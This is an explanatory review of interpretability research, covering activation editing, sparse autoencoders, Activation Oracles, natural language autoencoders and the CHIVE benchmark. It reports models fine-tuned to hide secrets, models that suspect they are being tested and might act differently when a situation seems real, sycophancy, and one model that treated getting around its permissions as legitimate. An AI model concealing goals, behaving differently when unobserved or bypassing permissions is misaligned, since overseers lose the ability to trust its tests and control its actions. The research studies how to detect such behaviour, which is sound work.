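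The alternative to prompting was to edit the activations. Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of synthetic examples to find the average difference between activations for Black and White candidates, and did the same for gender. After rescaling, each difference gives a direction u. The edit is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v is the activation, v · u is its position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Every activation ends up at b, so its position along u no longer distinguishes the groups. Karvonen and Marks made this edit at every token and every layer.

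In the four open models they edited, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and were always below 2.5. The edit also worked when a résumé signalled race only through membership of an alumni group, such as Howard University's, a historically Black institution. This is good evidence that the directions capture more than the names in the synthetic examples. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral and 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, but by 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma-3 models.

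The study gives good evidence that editing activations is more reliable than prompting, at least for open models. It did not test the edit on commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't normally access. The prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, and the study covered only Black and White candidates and two genders.

### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

Researchers can also remove directions while a model is still learning. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), by Helena Casademunt and co-authors including Karvonen, Marks and Nanda, uses this approach to address the problem that fine-tuning can teach a model more than its trainers intended. In emergent misalignment, for instance, a model trained on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

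Concept ablation fine-tuning starts with directions that stand for unwanted concepts. During training, it subtracts the part of each activation that lies along such a direction:

x′ = x − (x · u)u

Later layers then can't use that component, so strengthening it doesn't help the model fit the data, and the model has to fit it in some other way. The aim is for the model to learn the narrow task without the broader bad behaviour, with no change to the training data.

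### One success and several negative results

Karvonen's best-known evidence that SAEs can beat simpler methods comes from his consulting work. Benchify, a start-up, used a language model to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find bugs. The company didn't want the tests to contain regular expressions (regexes), patterns for matching text, but the model kept writing them. Karvonen worked on the problem with three co-authors, and Tilde Research published the result.

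Their system used SAE features to detect when the model was producing a regex and then steered it away. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks said this might be the first use of SAEs on a problem someone had come across in practice. Benchify had already tried better prompts and a second model to rewrite the answers. The SAE also did better than probes trained on examples the researchers had collected themselves.

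Marks suggested two reasons. Good examples that isolate regex use were hard to collect, and SAE steering had fewer side effects than changing the prompt. The instructions were so long that adding one to fix the regexes made the model break another. He expected larger models to follow long instructions better, which would make this problem disappear. He also thought there was about a 30% chance that the researchers had been unlucky with their probe data. Other commenters asked why the company couldn't just detect regexes in the output and generate that part again. Benchify did not put the system into production because it was focusing on parts of its product unrelated to machine learning.

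Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried a different task. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They hoped a probe using a few SAE entries would generalise better than an ordinary linear probe because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

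The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new data. A probe using one SAE entry could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when trained on the SAE's reconstruction, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

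The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, partly because of other negative results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simple baselines could match SAEs on several probing tasks where SAEs had looked promising. In *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark on two Gemma models, prompting beat every steering method tested, and SAEs were not competitive. Smith and colleagues described the few successes, including Karvonen's, as mostly "niche or contrived", since a concept as simple as a regex is probably easy for an SAE to capture. They did find Matryoshka SAEs encouraging.

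Marks disputed what the harmful-intent result showed. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise better, so the experiment tested a broader idea about classification. He thought interpretability was most likely to help where nobody can collect data that isolate the unwanted behaviour. Nanda replied that many results taken together had changed his mind, and that if SAEs were so useful, good applications should not be this hard to find.

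Both points are fair, and the experiments mostly cover different situations. Karvonen's case is one company's problem, involving a simple concept and poor training data. DeepMind's task had thousands of labelled examples, which favours an ordinary probe. But detecting harmful intent, as DeepMind tried to do, matters much more for safety than detecting regexes, and a method that only helps when labelled data is scarce will have fewer uses.

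Nanda (2025) explained the team's wider turn to practical problems in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude can tell that it is being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. The team's written statement, by Smith, Nanda and others, advises researchers to start with prompting, steering or probes and to design a new method only after these have failed.

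### The evidence in 2026

Results from 2026 have not settled the question. Because a real model's true features are unknown, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. This is stronger evidence against relying on fidelity than SAEBench could provide, although artificial data may differ from a real model's activations.

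The evidence for steering with SAEs has improved somewhat. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* understated how well SAEs can steer models, and find that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but they call their work only a partial rebuttal. Commercial use has been less encouraging. Goodfire once promoted SAE steering to software engineers but has since deprecated its SAE demo and programming interface, according to a February 2026 note on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*.

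Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile these results in *Position* by arguing that SAEs may be weaker for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. Harmful intent and the concepts in *AxBench* were known in advance. In DeepMind's study, SAEs were most clearly useful for discovery, when SAE probes quickly exposed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found that simple baselines could detect such flaws in a dataset about as well, so SAEs used for discovery still have to beat simpler methods.

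## Activation Oracles and the tests of their usefulness

An SAE gives a researcher a list of active dictionary entries to interpret. With an Activation Oracle, the researcher can instead ask whether a film review is positive, or which word a model is hiding, without training a new probe for each question.

### How an oracle reads activations

The oracle is a copy of the target model (the model under study), fine-tuned to take activations as input. To ask about a film review, a researcher runs the target on the review and saves its activations for, say, three tokens at layer 18. The prompt for the oracle then consists of the layer number, three placeholder tokens and a question. As the oracle processes this prompt, the software adds one saved activation at each placeholder, just after the oracle's second layer:

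h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the saved activation, and the bars stand for length. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), their lengths are 5 and 20. Dividing v by its length gives (0, 1), so h′ = (3, 4) + 5 · (0, 1) = (3, 9). A saved activation of (0, 2) would give the same result, because only the direction of v matters. Researchers can therefore insert activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without rescaling them first.

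The basic idea is older. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced it in 2024 as LatentQA, along with a way of fine-tuning a model to answer such questions. Later researchers trained similar models for narrow jobs, such as interpreting SAE features, and tested them on much the same jobs. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a general tool, so they widened the training data and tested the oracles on tasks very unlike their training. They used three kinds of data:

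- Questions about a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The oracle sees activations from a conversation in which the model is, for example, acting like a pirate, and has to describe its tone. This dataset came from Pan's group.
- Yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a statement is true.
- Context prediction, in which the oracle sees activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce the words that came before or after them. Any text can supply examples, so researchers can make as many as they like.

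The full training set had about a million examples. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion, which is little compute by the field's standards.

### Tests on planted secrets

The activations used to train the oracles all came from ordinary models. In the tests, the oracles had to read activations from models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something, and the answer never appeared in the text those models were processing.

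The best-known test uses 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to play the game Taboo by giving hints for a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, and the best interpretability baseline 4% of the time. The oracle needed only one question, whereas people had tuned the baseline pipelines for each task. A second group of models hid what they had learned about the user's gender, and a third followed coded instructions without revealing them. On this third group, the oracle scored 59% and the best interpretability baseline 52%.

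Methods that don't use the model's internals were stronger competitors. The best of them had the model continue a sentence that began "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat these methods on two of the three kinds of secret.

For the fourth test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice, mixed with ordinary chat. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same harmless prompt, gave the oracle the difference in activations, and asked it what had changed. The oracle did about as well as the interpretability baselines. Only one of the six models had become broadly misaligned, so the test mostly shows that an oracle can identify the subject of the fine-tuning.

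The best oracles matched or beat every interpretability baseline on all four tasks, and the best method of any kind on three. More varied training data usually helped. Of 12 combinations of model and test, 10 did best with the full mixture.

The value of these results depends on whether models with planted behaviour, known as model organisms, are a fair substitute for models that pick up a behaviour naturally. *The Model Organism Lottery* casts substantial doubt on whether they are. It tests oracles, SAEs, steering and another method on several versions of the same planted behaviours, and finds that the results depend strongly on how the researchers trained the model. It also concludes that current interpretability methods are less capable than earlier work suggested.

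### Vague answers and invented details

*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a March 2026 post by Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, reports tests of the published oracles on more realistic tasks. The target model was mainly Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning, and the questions were about what it was thinking as it solved problems in mathematics, physics and logic.

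About half of the answers, 49.4%, were too vague to be useful. An answer might be that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any mathematics problem. More specific answers were often wrong. When the model was calculating how many ways plates can be arranged in a circle, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a puzzle about melting ice cubes, the answer mentioned eggs laid by two hens.

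Correct answers were also hard to interpret, because the oracle might only be recovering the text the model had read, which the critics call text inversion. About 600,000 of the million training examples taught the oracle to recover nearby words. If it says the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, and the previous sentence mentions modular arithmetic, it may only have recovered that sentence, which anyone could have read directly. The oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. When asked about facts that a Chinese model conceals, it did as well or better without any activations.

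Jakkli and colleagues therefore designed tasks on which recovering the text would not help. In one, they gave the model complete and incomplete versions of 25 problems. One problem, for example, gave either a swimming pool's length and width or only its floor area. They took neutral words from the model's solutions to the complete versions, spliced the same words into its solutions to the incomplete ones, and collected activations at those words in both. An oracle that read the model's state should have noticed when the model lacked information, but the oracle they tested gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. The activations at those words may not have encoded this, so a perfect oracle might have failed too.

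That doubt applies less to the sycophancy test, in which the model changed its answer to suit the user's stated preference. The oracle's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.60. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A linear probe reached 0.77 on the same activations, but that score is probably too high because the researchers tested the probe on its training data.

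The oracles did better in some cases. When asked to choose among four possible reasons for a change of direction in the model's reasoning, the oracle was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the same few words, but the test had only 15 questions. The oracle also detected a weak steering vector for pirate speech before the text showed any change. If narrow fine-tuning leaves a similar constant trace in the activations, this may help explain the good results on model organisms.

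An oracle's accuracy can also depend on the model it is trained on. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from Taboo models and expected them to become specialists. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the unmodified model found the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and only 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still detect the word inside the failing oracles, so the information had reached them but they had learned not to report it.

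In another experiment, oracles built from two models that already had planted quirks rarely identified those quirks. An auditor may therefore need a clean earlier version of a suspect model to build the oracle from, which may not exist if the behaviour appeared during the original training.

### An improved recipe

Nanda supervised the critical post and, with Karvonen, mentored the attempt to fix the problems it described. Bauer and colleagues made four changes to the training:

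- They replaced the LatentQA conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but might be answerable from its activations.
- They took the context-prediction examples from text that the target model had written itself, instead of from web pages.
- They gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one.
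- They doubled the strength of the inserted activations.

Together these changes raised the score on AObench, the team's new set of tests, from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where guessing scores 0. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. The score for giving specific rather than vague answers more than doubled, from 0.076 to 0.205, but was still low.

The team also defended the original oracles on some points. The oracles tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the activations, which makes their accuracy look like guessing. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC, which compares how strongly it favoured "Yes" in each case, of 0.83. This doesn't clearly answer the criticism, because the March post had already reported its sycophancy results as AUC. The second point, about how many activations the oracle sees, is more convincing. When asked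 why a model was about to change its mind, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was better than the result of asking the target model with the full text.

Bauer and colleagues report marginal gains in capability but substantial gains in ease of use. Their oracles still often invent details. Repeating a question helps, because answers that recur are more reliable. On a Taboo test, keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised precision from about 47% to 94%, but left an answer for only 19% of the cases. Oracles trained further on specific tasks did not beat simple linear probes. In many settings, a person can learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

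### Why look inside a model at all

If reading the text often works as well, the case for tools like oracles depends on situations where the text is not enough. Karvonen has argued that tests of a model's behaviour have a basic limit that gets worse as models improve. People control everything a model sees, and they can save, replay or invent situations. A capable model could therefore treat any interaction as a possible test. Making a test more realistic doesn't remove the problem, since realistic situations can also be staged.

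A model that can never rule out that it is being tested might behave well in real use too. But its developers would be relying on that uncertainty, and the model could act differently as soon as it judged an opportunity to be real. In a related argument, *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows formally that if a model may know it is being tested, good behaviour in a finite number of tests can't establish its underlying goals. The paper stresses that such tests are still informative because they narrow down what the model might be like.

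This is a reason to want evidence from activations, but it doesn't show that existing tools can supply it. Anthropic has tried to do so with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The score is

share explained = 1 − E/V

where E is the average squared error of the rebuilt activations and V is the error from always guessing the average activation. If V is 10 and E is 3, the share is 0.7, and the published NLAs reach between 0.6 and 0.8. An oracle can only learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. An NLA doesn't need answers, because the original activation is the standard of comparison.

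The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they often contain false details. For a text about a dynasty, an NLA may name a king the text doesn't mention. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLA descriptions indicated that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested but didn't write this. These readings were more common on test conversations than on real ones, and they became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This is fairly good evidence that NLAs detect something related to the suspicion, although nobody can check what the model believed.

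### CHIVE

CHIVE tests whether such tools help explain behaviour that no one planted. An explanation of why a model did something implies a prediction about what it would do if the prompt were different, and a researcher can check the prediction by changing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues automated this in four steps:

1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
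2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function that takes two numbers, called "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, the first number, then adds the second. With 10 and 2 it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers. The names had caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 answers when the investigator renamed the two numbers "a" and "b".

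Each investigation costs about one to two dollars. The written explanations may be partly wrong, so the researchers use only the measured results as correct answers, turning them into claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims are difficult to spot because the investigator had picked each of those edits as worth trying.

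A predictor agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments, then reads the conversation and estimates the probability that a claim is true. Some predictors can also make up to five calls to an Activation Oracle, an NLA or an SAE. Predictors with any of these tools did no better than those that only read the conversation. The result was the same for two target models and with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. It also didn't change after Claude Fable 5 worked overnight to find better prompts and settings for the tools.

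The tools did affect the answers. In the Gemma case, the NLA described the model as probably generating a number between min and max, which pointed to the names as the cause. But other outputs missed the relevant fact or misled the predictor, which cancelled out the gains. The tools usually described the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see, but almost never connected them. The NLA's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

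### What the result means for safety reports

Anthropic uses tools like these in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In one card, Anthropic reports that a model viewed getting around its permissions as a legitimate strategy. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it viewed the strategy as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as "suggestive evidence" and testing them by changing the prompt or the activations where possible. They note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool with simply reading the transcript, so it is hard to tell how much the tool added.

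They don't conclude that the tools are useless. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story, while a model that writes code to fool a grader may have a clearer internal representation of what it is doing. The predictors in CHIVE could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't apply to steering.

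Marks, a co-author, raised a stronger reservation in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the work. He called CHIVE a fair test and said it had lowered his opinion of the tools, but he expects interpretability to help most where experiments on behaviour are impractical. For instance, a model may refrain from serious harm only because it recognises that it is being tested, and it is very hard to build a convincing scenario in which it could kill someone. By contrast, anyone can answer any of CHIVE's questions by editing the prompt and rerunning the model.

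This is the situation Karvonen describes in his argument about staged tests. Neither CHIVE nor any other benchmark that gets its answers from behaviour can show whether the tools work there. Still, the researchers say that failing to find simple causes is a bad sign for harder cases. Another commenter suggested that many of the behaviours might come from plain correlations in the training data. For example, a model may favour the first show in a list because such lists usually start with the best one, in which case a tool would have little reasoning to detect.

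### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used these experiments as training data, teaching two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved on new investigations, including some based on conversations from a source not used in training.

They also improved on a standard test in which researchers plant a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and ask whether removing it would change the answer, even though the training had not included such hints. Earlier methods had generalised only narrowly, for example from one style of hint to another. The larger model produced its training data by investigating itself, so its improvement did not come from copying a stronger model.

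Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. Only the larger model improved notably, and only on the hint test, where its score rose from 0.59 to 0.68. When other models had to predict the effect of an edit, the explanations helped the weaker ones, but the stronger ones did better with the conversation alone.

The team also looked for privileged access, meaning information about itself that a model can use and an outsider can't. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The reverse experiment gave the same result. The models had apparently learned what a model like Qwen or Llama tends to do, which another model can learn just as easily. Other researchers had found privileged access on the hint test with the same two models, and the team could not explain the difference.

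Karvonen called the results "weaker than I had hoped". Even the larger model did not convincingly beat Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and only read the conversations. He had expected at least some privileged access, and had heard of other unpublished projects that also found none. He took this as a sign that information only the model has is hard to bring out through training.
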